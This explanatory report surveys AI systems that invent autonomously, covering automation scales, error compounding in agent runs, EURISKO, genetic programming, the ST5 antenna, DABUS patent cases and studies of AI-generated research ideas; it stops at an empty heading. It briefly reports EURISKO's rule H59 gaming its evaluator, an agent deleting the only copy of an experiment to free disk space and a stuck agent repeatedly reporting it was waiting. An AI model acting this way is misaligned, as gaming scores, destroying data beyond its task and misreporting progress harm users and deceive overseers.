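# AI That Invents and Builds Without Human Involvement: What Exists and What Is Expected

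## What inventing without human involvement would require

An autonomous invention system is an AI system that chooses a problem and develops a working, tested solution with no human input after someone switches it on. If such systems became dependable, the supply of new technology would depend less on the number of trained people working on it and more on computing power, materials and laboratory time. AI systems already write software, propose designs, run experiments and score the results, but systems whose results nobody checks are much rarer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve their own outputs, their own machinery or AI research itself, and sorts them by how much people still take part. In most of the work, software measured whether something had improved, while people audited the outcomes and decided what went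 into use. Systems that generate, validate and apply their own changes without human review were scarce in every category. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced systems inside companies.

An invention is something new that works and serves a purpose. A perpetual-motion machine fails because it does not work, and a second copy of a good corkscrew fails because it is not new. "New" has to mean new to the world, since a system that has absorbed millions of documents can easily reproduce an old device that its user has never seen. (Patent law has further tests, and its own idea of who can be an inventor.)

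A discovery, unlike an invention, finds something that was already there, as when a biologist notices that a mould kills bacteria. Turning the mould into a medicine that a factory can produce takes inventions. A proof shows that a statement follows from accepted assumptions, and nobody has to build anything or find a use for it. An optimized setting is the best value for something that somebody else made adjustable, such as the oven temperature that gives the crispest bread. The borders between these categories are not sharp. A search over settings starts to look like invention when it finds an arrangement that nobody had listed among the options. Still, the distinction matters for interpreting the evidence, because a system that proves theorems or tunes settings usually receives a fully stated problem and a way to check the answer, while an inventor often has neither.

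### The invention cycle

Inventing a jar opener for people with weak hands might begin when someone watches a parent struggle with a pickle jar and decides to spend a few months on that problem rather than another. She supplies the goal and a sense of what matters to other people. She then proposes an idea, such as a rubber cone that grips lids of any size, drawing on what she knows of the openers already in shops. To design it, she chooses the angle of the cone, the grade of rubber and the shape of the handle, balancing grip against price. To build it, she needs money for materials, a 3D printer for the mould, and hands to pour the rubber.

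Then she tests it. She can take measurements with a force gauge and fifty jars, but she also needs a few volunteers with arthritis, and their consent. The cone grips well but the handle slips in wet hands, so she keeps the cone, discards the handle and returns to the design. To make this decision, she needs a standard for "good enough" and the authority to keep spending or stop. Putting the opener to use requires a manufacturer, a contract, compliance with safety rules, and someone who is accountable if the rubber makes a customer ill.

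Inventing involves choosing a problem, proposing an idea, designing it, building it, testing it, deciding what to keep, and putting it to use. Most inventions go through some of these stages many times. Much of what a person contributes is goals, money, equipment and permission rather than ingenuity.

An owner might give a system a budget, a stocked workshop and standing permission to buy materials, then leave, and the system would still count as autonomous. It is harder to decide how much the owner's instructions can specify. If they ask for a rubber cone that opens a standard lid with a stated force, a person has already chosen the problem and proposed the idea. If they say only "make something useful for old people", the system has to do both. Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they discuss why people still set the direction of AI research. Part of the difficulty is checking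 whether a result is good, and better checking methods can reduce it. Those methods don't help with the earlier step of choosing what is worth evaluating.

### Models, agents and evaluators

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. By predicting repeatedly, it writes answers, plans and computer code. A model called once produces its text and stops. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and uses tools such as a code runner, a browser or laboratory equipment. It observes the current situation, chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it meets a stopping condition. The harness is the software around the model, including its instructions, tools and memory. For the jar opener, an agent could write the printer file, start the printer, read the force gauge and change the angle of the cone.

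An AI system can improve an invention only if something distinguishes better versions from worse ones. An evaluator does this by scoring each candidate, and it can be a program, simulator, experiment or model. Chen and colleagues call an evaluator a "verifier" if it comes with a guarantee of soundness, as a formal proof checker does, and a "judge" if it is a trained or prompted model without one. They rank evaluation signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals.

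Developers of self-improving AI systems have mostly chosen problems where results are easy to check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which proposes one such system, counted 45 others and found that 69% of them measured improvement against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a number to maximize. For a jar opener, a machine can check the force needed to turn the lid, but not whether a woman with arthritis still uses the opener after a month, so an agent that optimizes the force may never learn whether she does.

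### Degrees of automation

AI's contribution can range from checking spelling to making a finished product, so a graded scale helps. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published by the research organization Epoch AI in June 2026, breaks the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The paper is named after O\*NET, a US database that breaks occupations into tasks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the same scale with the labels AL0 to AL5, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

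| Level | Epoch AI's term | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | "AI adds nothing" |
| AL1 | Marginal | "occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming, or polishing writeups", with no change in how the work is done or who does it |
| AL2 | Assists | "meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task"; the human "mostly drives and reviews everything" |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does "large chunks under close human direction"; the human "still makes calls and stitches things together" |
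| AL4 | Leads | AI completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask"; the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| AL5 | Autonomous | "end to end with little or no human involvement" |

Epoch AI's description of the top level allows a little human help, while IT之家 describes Anthropic's AL5 as work that needs no human intervention. A system that needs a technician to clear a jammed printer once a month fits the looser description, but an autonomous invention system has to run without that help. No work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5 by August 2026, although Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

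Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are subjective. They also apply to each task separately, and averaging them can hide a low rating on a task that still needs a person. If a system works at AL5 on six stages of the invention cycle and at AL3 on the seventh, a person is still needed in every cycle.

### One stage, one success, or many

The weakest claim about AI and invention is that a system did one stage by itself. For example, a person chooses a problem, an agent designs a rubber cone overnight to solve it, and a person casts the cone in the morning. That may save weeks of work, but it doesn't show whether the system could have done the other stages.

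A stronger claim is that a system did every stage once. A single success shows that this is possible, but not how many attempts it took. A system that succeeds in only 5% of its runs has a 92% chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts, so a patient developer can nearly always show a working example. If the developer picked the good result out of the fifty, a person decided which invention was worth keeping.

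A system that did every stage reliably, across many problems, would change how technology gets made. It would need to be both reliable and robust. Reliability is a high success rate over repeated runs. Robustness means that the success rate holds up when conditions change, such as when the system has to make another kind of product, use a worn printer, or work with rubber from a different supplier. A system that made a hundred good jar openers in a row but failed at its first bicycle pump would be reliable at making jar openers but not robust.

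### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose an invention takes twenty steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time regardless of the others, and a single failure ruins the result. If each of $N$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all of them succeed is $p^N$, which here is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. With a hundred steps, it drops to 0.6%. To complete all twenty steps 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time, or fail roughly once in 390 attempts.

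People are not that accurate either. They finish long projects because they notice mistakes and fix them. To add this to the calculation, let an evaluator inspect every step and catch a share $d$ of the errors, and let the agent try again once, with the same chance of success as before. A step now ends well with probability $p + (1-p)\,d\,p$. For $p = 0.95$ the results are:

| Errors caught | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
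|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 59% | 7% |
| 80% | 79% | 30% |
| 90% | 86% | 48% |
| All | 95% | 78% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. A perfect evaluator and a single retry help the twenty-step project as much as cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. But the calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the evaluator never rejects good work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that misread the thread on the lid once may well misread it again.

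### How real runs go wrong

Measurements on whole tasks show that AI agents are dependable only on much shorter tasks than those they can sometimes complete. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. At that ratio, an agent that completed ten-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of only about two hours 80% of the time.

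A constant risk of failure per minute of human working time, the continuous version of the chain above, comes fairly close to this. Ord proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), and it gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. The 80% horizon should then be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$ of the 50% horizon, or about a third, but the measured gap between them is wider. Later analyses fitted curves in which the risk declines as a task goes on, and Ord gave up the constant rate in 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why the data cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as they settle into a task. If an agent nearly always completes one kind of task and nearly always fails another, the combined curve drops quickly and then flattens, even if the risk within each task never changes. Researchers would need records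 of individual steps to find out whether agents catch their errors.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assembled such records for 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each. After that mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. If agents recovered at the same rate in the twenty-step example, roughly 55% of runs would succeed, made up of the 36% without a mistake and 30.5% of the remaining 64%. The runs in the study all predate the models released in autumn 2026, which may recover more often.

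The same records are evidence against the assumption that steps are independent, since one wrong step made the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This clustering can raise the share of flawless runs. If the overall error rate stays at 5% and each error makes the next step twelve times as likely to be wrong, about 51% of twenty-step runs contain no mistake, compared with 36% under independence. The errors are concentrated in the other runs, which are therefore harder to rescue. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes this kind of split, in which runs either end fine or derail catastrophically, and calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

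*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The team used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs and found that the error typically entered in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents repair their errors. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy, so restoring an earlier state and retrying would have repeated it.

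In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents recovered from mistakes mostly through outside feedback. Software agents were poor at noticing their own mistakes but often recovered because the programs they worked on returned errors that exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck because they lacked such feedback. Even a passing score could be misleading. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark counted the run as solved.

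## Earlier machines credited with inventions

People credited computer programs with inventions decades before language models existed. These programs could search through designs for days with little supervision, but only after somebody had chosen the problem, described the permitted parts and written the evaluator. Stephen Thaler went further and argued in courts around the world that his system DABUS had invented two products by itself.

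### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO in 1976 to overcome the limits of his earlier program, AM. He had given AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look for extreme examples". From these, AM arrived at multiplication, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, as the journalist George Johnson reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). But after about 200 discoveries, the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics for set theory worked poorly in number theory, and he wanted a program that would produce new heuristics as it ran.

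AM had formed new mathematical concepts by making small changes to the code of old ones. When Lenat tried this on heuristics, the altered rules were nearly always useless. He therefore divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled "slots" for its conditions, actions, past usefulness and so on. A change to one slot usually produced another meaningful rule. Heuristics now had the same format as every other concept, so the program could apply them to each other.

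Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes one such change. A heuristic rule called H12 had often succeeded, and another rule recommended generalizing any rule that had. EURISKO therefore replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR. The new version passed a preliminary relevance check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, gave each a limited chance of being followed, and recorded how they performed. One that survived forbade replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. Lenat had also hoped EURISKO could usefully rewrite the code that controlled it, but those attempts always produced bugs.

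EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. After some 10,000 battles it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of its rivals had about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO won the national tournament with this fleet in 1981, and won again with a different one in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules.

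Lenat steered the search throughout. Each morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He split the credit for the victory "about 60/40%" in his own favour, and thought that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The split is only his impression, but he had more reason than anyone to exaggerate the program's share.

Much of the fleet's strength came from loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, which made the first hit harmless. This was fair in a tournament, though Lenat acknowledged that little of it would apply to real ships. Loopholes within the program did more damage. A heuristic called H59 reached nearly the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list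 of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. This is evaluator gaming, which means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. EURISKO's rules could alter any safeguard in the code, so Lenat had to prevent them from changing a small part of the program.

EURISKO also designed a three-dimensional circuit element that computed two logical functions at once. Lenat relied on James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, who judged that the program was working in too much physical detail and moved it to a coarser level. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and Gibbons would then work out how to build it in hardware. Lenat concluded that automated discovery suited fields that people had barely explored and in which a program could simulate its experiments or carry them out directly.

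### Genetic programming and a patented controller

Engineering has many problems that a computer can simulate, and John Koza, also at Stanford, applied evolutionary search to them. Evolutionary search produces variants of the best candidates so far, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats. In Koza's version, genetic programming, each candidate is a computer program or a design, which the computer stores as a branching tree of parts. A run goes like this:

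1. The computer generates a population of random trees from a list of permitted parts.
2. It runs or simulates each one and gives it a fitness score for how well it meets the goal.
3. It selects parents by lot, with better odds for better scores. Weak candidates keep a small chance, since they may contain a useful branch.
4. In crossover, it cuts a branch from each of two parents and swaps them, which gives two new trees. It copies some other parents unchanged and makes random changes to a few.
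5. The new trees replace the old population, and the computer returns to step 2 until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

Suppose one tree describes a device that reacts quickly but overshoots its target, and another describes one that is slow but steady. Crossover may put the steadying branch into the quick device. Usually the result is worse than both parents, and selection removes it. The method works because the computer can afford a great many failures. (Some newer systems use a language model to write the variants, and researchers have evolved the layouts of neural networks in a similar way.)

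Koza's patented example is a controller, a device that keeps some quantity at a target, as cruise control does with a car's speed. The standard industrial type is the PID controller. If $e(t)$ is the gap between the target and the actual value at time $t$, its output is

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The first term of a PID controller responds to the present error, the second to its accumulated history and the third to how fast it is changing. Engineers choose the three constants, often with published tuning rules. Choosing better constants would only optimize a setting, but genetic programming could also add, remove and reconnect components, so the result did not have to be a PID controller. According to *John Koza's Publications*, one evolved controller outperformed tuning rules that Åström and Hägglund had published in 1995, on the set of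 industrial processes the two engineers had specified.

Koza and two colleagues applied for a patent on three new controllers and a set of tuning rules in July 2002, and it was granted on 25 January 2005. The patent, *Apparatus for improved general-purpose PID and non-PID controllers* (Keane, Koza and Streeter, 2005), lists the three men as inventors, so nobody had to decide whether the computer counted as an inventor. Popular Science (2006) credited Koza's method with solving complex engineering problems "with virtually no human guidance". That may be a reasonable description of what happened while the program ran, but people first had to choose the problem, the parts and the fitness score.

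Most of what genetic programming produced was not new. *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence*, a conference abstract, counts 36 results from the method that could compete with human work. Twenty of them infringed an existing patent or duplicated what a patented invention did, and two were patentable new inventions. Reproducing a patented circuit without copying it is still impressive, because a patent examiner judged the original to be inventive. But it only shows that a machine can do work of that standard on problems that people already know have a good answer.

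### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission used an evolved design in orbit. Its three satellites, each about half a metre across, needed small antennas that could communicate over a wide range of angles. Linden, Hornby and colleagues described each candidate antenna as a series of instructions to extend a wire or turn in a new direction. Their software simulated the resulting shape and calculated

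$$F = V \times G \times S,$$

where $V$ penalized power reflected back from the antenna, $G$ penalized weak signals at the required angles, and $S$ penalized an uneven signal as the satellite spun. Lower scores were better. Evolution arrived at a crooked wire with what the engineers called an unusual organic-looking structure.

The engineers had made several important decisions first. Their original design had four identical arms, and they were already testing it for flight when the mission moved to a much lower orbit. A symmetrical four-armed antenna has a blind spot directly overhead, which was unacceptable in the new orbit, so they restricted the search to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to manufacture precisely, and rewrote the fitness score. They then had a new design and a prototype within a month.

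The evolved antenna met the mission's requirements in a test chamber and went into space on 22 March 2006. On a model of the spacecraft, two conventional antennas from a contractor achieved 38% efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. Designing and building the evolved antenna took about three person-months, compared with five for the conventional one. This still left substantial work for people, who fabricated the antenna, tested it and approved it for flight.

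### DABUS and the courts

Thaler, who runs Imagination Engines in Missouri, said that DABUS had done more than carry out a search set up by engineers. AIwire's *Should AI Systems Be Considered As 'Inventors' on US Patent Applications?* (2021) describes the two inventions as a food container and a flashing warning light, which the application called a "neural flame". According to The Asia Business Daily, he maintained that DABUS had created both independently after learning general knowledge, and he filed applications in 16 countries that named it as the inventor.

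Assessing this claim requires knowing what Thaler had put into DABUS, how many ideas it produced, and who noticed that these two were worth patenting. If he picked them out of thousands, he did part of the inventing. The litigation revealed little about this because most of the courts only had to decide whether a patent application can name a machine as its inventor.

In 2022, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that the text of the Patent Act requires a human inventor (Foley & Lardner, 2022). The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2023. In December 2023, the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Thaler's appeal, stating that "DABUS is not a person at all" (Insurance Journal, 2023). The judges said they were not deciding whether technical advances by autonomous machines should be patentable.

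The European Patent Office and the courts of New Zealand also refused, according to Law360 Canada's *Canadian Intellectual Property Office rules AI cannot be inventor*. An Australian court initially agreed with Thaler, but its decision was overturned on appeal. South Africa granted him a patent after checking only the formalities. Neither that patent nor the refusals are evidence of whether DABUS worked alone.

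Japan's Intellectual Property High Court held in January 2025 that only inventions made by a natural person qualify for a patent, and the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, as SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law centre, reported. Under that ruling, an invention made by a machine alone cannot receive a Japanese patent, whoever applies. South Korea's lower courts have also rejected DABUS, and a Supreme Court decision is still pending, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). In Canada, Thaler has appealed against a 2025 refusal, and a hearing was expected in the second half of 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *Appeal Filed Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI*.

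### Who conceived the invention?

Under US patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. Conceiving an invention means forming a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete working invention in one's own mind, clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could build it without extensive research or experimentation. A general goal or a research plan is not enough, so someone who tells a machine to "make something useful for old people" has not conceived the jar opener it produces.

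The US Patent and Trademark Office applied this test to AI in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025), which replaced guidance from February 2024. The earlier guidance assessed a person's contribution with factors that courts developed for joint inventors. The Office now uses those factors only when an invention has several human contributors, because an AI system is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor. It treats AI systems as tools that may "provide services and generate ideas", like laboratory equipment and research databases. Examiners must reject applications that name an AI system as an inventor, but they generally presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors.

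Calling AI a tool does not settle who the inventor is when the AI supplies the whole idea. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, conclude that an autonomous system's output has no inventor unless a human forms the definite idea. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think a person may now qualify as an inventor by recognizing a valuable AI output and pursuing it. On their reading, Thaler might have qualified as the inventor of the container simply by seeing its value. According to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), which summarized an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, the USPTO's guidance does not bind the courts, and judges had not ruled on its approach by November 2026.

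On 2 April 2026, the Federal Circuit held a company's patents invalid in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* because the company had left an inventor off them and could no longer find him to correct the mistake (Crowell & Moring, *Who Invented That?*, 2026). The case did not concern AI, but IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that AI-assisted work can create a similar problem, since its records may show plenty of human activity without establishing which person conceived the invention.

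Nixon Peabody's lawyers advise companies to make sure every claim in a patent has a human inventor, and to keep prompts showing that the AI only carried out a person's instructions. The names on a patent are a poor measure of how much a machine did, because companies have a financial reason to emphasize what people contributed, while developers who want to advertise an autonomous system have the opposite incentive.

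## Choosing a problem and proposing something new

Patents record who claimed an idea, so researchers studying what AI can come up with have to examine the ideas themselves. In most of their experiments, a person chose the problem and an agent proposed solutions, which were usually combinations of known methods. Agents have become much better at deciding which experiment to run next, but there is less evidence that they can tell which problems are worth working on.

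### How an agent produces ideas

A basic idea-producing agent reads some papers, writes far more ideas than it needs and throws most of them away. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose research on language models. It worked in four steps:

1. The agent took a topic, such as reducing factual errors, and retrieved up to 120 papers from a database. It scored them for relevance and for how likely they were to inspire a project.
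2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas on the topic. Each prompt included ten of the better papers, six examples of good ideas, and the titles of earlier ideas with an instruction not to repeat them.
3. A program compared the ideas and deleted near-duplicates.
4. The surviving ideas played a five-round tournament. In each round, the model compared pairs of ideas with similar scores and gave a point to the better one.

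Only about 5% of the ideas remained after the third step, so the 4,000 ideas included roughly 200 different ones. The tournament was also imperfect. Given pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, the model picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Si also ranked the ideas by hand, and only 17 of the resulting 49 picks matched the agent's.

Language models repeat themselves partly because of how they work. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, explain that a model predicts each word from the preceding text, so its first ideas pull later ones towards them. Companies then train models on human ratings, and if raters prefer familiar answers, the models learn to give typical ones. Separate sessions also draw on the same training, so a thousand users who ask for a new kitchen gadget may get much the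 same list. Some prompts help. A user can ask for brief summaries first and then tell the model to make them bolder and more distinct, or can ask it to answer as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps. (Telling people to diversify their ideas has almost no effect.)

Some newer systems look for ideas in other fields. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. The first looks for a weakness that existing solutions share, the second searches other fields for a mechanism that overcame a similar difficulty, and the third writes the proposal. For example, a system that recommends films can run faster by borrowing a method from web search engines, which quickly collect a rough set of candidates and then rank them more slowly and carefully. IdeaScientist scored 14% higher than the best open-source competitor, mainly because of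 its novelty scores. But the scores came from the same language model that IdeaScientist was built on. The training also rewarded proposals partly for agreeing with what human researchers had proposed for the same problem, which teaches a system to predict people's ideas as well as to produce new ones.

### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

In the first large comparison of research ideas from AI and human experts, Si and colleagues asked 49 researchers to write ideas and 79 to review both these and an AI agent's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the experts', though perhaps slightly less feasible.

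This advantage disappeared when people carried the ideas out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 24 of the agent's ideas and 19 of the experts' to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each. New reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
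|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' on all four measures. Their averages also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the results show that the AI ideas lost their lead but not that they were worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The warning about method still applies, because reviewers' scores for untested ideas were mostly poor predictors of how the projects turned out.

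*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents have better ideas when they choose their own reading. The study covered 33 models and 40 narrow research areas in computer science, physics, biology, chemistry and medicine. In one condition, a model received a fixed list of papers and proposed a hypothesis. In the other, it received only the name of the area and could make ten calls to a literature search tool. A program then retrieved earlier work to compare with each hypothesis, and three models, including two of those tested, scored the hypothesis from 1 to 10 on five qualities.

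Among the 28 models in the main analysis, searching raised feasibility by 1.21 points, clarity by 0.63 and specificity by 0.58. The change in originality (−0.14) was not statistically significant. An agent that searches finds real methods and datasets to name in its proposal, which makes the proposal easier to carry out but no more original. The benefit also depended on the model, with the strongest quarter gaining 0.76 points overall and the weakest quarter losing 0.18. The search process seems to matter more than the papers it finds, since models given a fixed list of the papers from their own earlier searches kept very little of the gain.

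The best model averaged 6.33 with search, while a set of award-winning human papers, rewritten in the same format, averaged 7.71. Models assigned all these scores, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their checks against human judgment support the originality score least. They have not yet asked experts in each field to rate the novelty of the ideas.

### Letting the agent choose the problem

In all of these experiments, people supplied at least the topic. IdeaScientist also needs a stated problem and a shortcoming of current solutions. *Pro² Agent* (2026), from Google and Johns Hopkins University, describes an agent that does part of this work itself. It keeps a list of what might be preventing success, tests these possibilities in controlled experiments and updates the list. This helps it choose what to work on within a task, but someone else still chooses the task.

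*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) gave an agent more choice than even The AI Scientist has. The AI Scientist produces whole research papers, but in a subfield that its user names. Fujimura's instructions set the area in one or two sentences and left the question to the agent. The agent first wrote down the three most obvious questions so that it could recognize them as obvious. It then listed at least six recent technologies, looked for people outside computer science whom each might help, and wrote at least twelve more questions. It discarded any that had a predictable answer, had no public data to check against, or didn't need the technology. A second model criticized the top five. The agent then scored the questions itself for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and chose the one with the highest total.

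In five consecutive runs, the agent chose a question, did the research on a laptop and wrote a paper, all without human advice. It considered 77 questions in total. The papers covered topics such as tree cover, crop diversity and how to map small wetlands. Two other AI models reviewed the papers and gave them average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. According to 19 of their 20 reviews, the result could partly be predicted from how the study was set up. No human has yet evaluated the papers. Fujimura decided to count the first run only after seeing the results of three others.

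The thirteen development runs before these show how much the human's sentence or two mattered. When given no area, the agent listed two questions, picked a classical probability problem and stopped after about 12 minutes of its three-hour limit. When the instructions named computer science, it proposed studies of caching and storage, apparently because its instructions limited how much storage it could use. After Fujimura replaced the field with a hint about societal problems, 14 of the 15 candidates concerned such problems. Other parts of the instructions also changed between runs, so these were not controlled tests.

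Although societal problems are a broad area, four of the agent's five papers used satellite data in a format that became available in 2025, and no run had access to the others. The procedure required a recent technology with open data and a public way to check the answer, and few resources met all of these requirements. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) warns of a related bias in choosing problems, the McNamara fallacy, which is the habit of attending to what is easy to measure and ignoring the rest.

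Some good problems also don't appear in anything a model can read. De Freitas and colleagues point to "lead users", people who build their own products because their needs are so extreme that existing ones have failed them. Much of what they know comes from practice, and they may never write it down. The woman who watched her parent struggle with a pickle jar had this kind of knowledge. An agent could find complaints about jars online, but only if somebody had posted them.

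### When AI designs AI

Agents' designs are easier to compare with human ones when the problem is fixed and many people have already published solutions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, chose six such problems in AI: recognizing birds in photographs, labelling emotions in text, classifying the nodes of a network, predicting links in another network, and two kinds of forecasting. They collected 327 published human solutions and tested six agents on every problem, with and without a prepared set of human papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. Each configuration had up to 24 hours on a single Nvidia V100, a graphics chip (GPU) introduced in 2017, and could submit up to ten solutions.

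In 10 of the 72 configurations, the agent matched or beat the best human result. Eight of those were on the emotion task, leaving only 2 successes in the 60 configurations on the other five problems. On one forecasting problem, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the best human method's.

To measure how different the designs were, the team broke each method into modules, such as how it prepares the data and how it combines predictions. If $x_v(m)$ is the choice that method $m$ makes for module $v$, the distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ:

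$$d(m_1, m_2) = \sum_{v} \mathbb{1}\left[x_v(m_1) \neq x_v(m_2)\right].$$

An agent's distance from human work is its distance from the closest human method in the collection. Here is an invented example with four modules for recognizing birds:

| Module | Human method A | Human method B | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image preparation | Crop to the bird | Use the whole photo | Crop to the bird |
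| Type of network | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 1 |
| Training goal | Name the species | Tell similar birds apart | Name the species |
| Final answer | One network's answer | Average of five networks | Average of five networks |

The agent's method differs from A in one module and from B in three, so its distance from human work is 1. No earlier method in the table combined these four choices, but a person had already made each one.

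In the real data, 45.3% of the agents' methods had a distance of 0, meaning they matched a human design in every module. Another 28.4% differed from the closest human design in one module. Overall, 96.8% fitted within the "design spaces" derived from human methods. A typical agent configuration tried only three or four different designs in up to ten submissions.

The 96.8% figure makes the agents look slightly more imitative than they were. When an agent made a choice that fitted an existing module but appeared in no human method, the team added it to the design space. Even a new type of network could therefore count as within the space, at a distance of 1. A better measure of imitation is that 95.3% of the individual choices had already appeared in the human methods. There is no comparable figure for people, because the team built the spaces from the human methods.

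Unusual designs did not do especially well. None of the 23 methods outside the design spaces ranked in the top quarter for its task. MLEvolve, an agent built specifically for machine-learning research, departed furthest from human designs and had the worst average results. On the weather-forecasting task, however, the best method differed from the closest human design in three modules. All ten configurations that reached the human level used a method that combined the predictions of several models, a standard way to gain a little accuracy.

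The agents made little use of the human work available to them. When the team supplied papers and code, the agents opened only 5.4% of them. Five of the six agents could search the internet, but they looked up existing methods for their task in only 2 of 60 configurations. Supplying the papers and code improved the results in 20 comparisons and worsened them in 15.

The agents had a day on one old chip, which is not much compute for AI research, and the published human methods did not have to stay within that limit. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the success rate is probably out of date, and the degree of imitation may be too.

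### Choosing the next experiment

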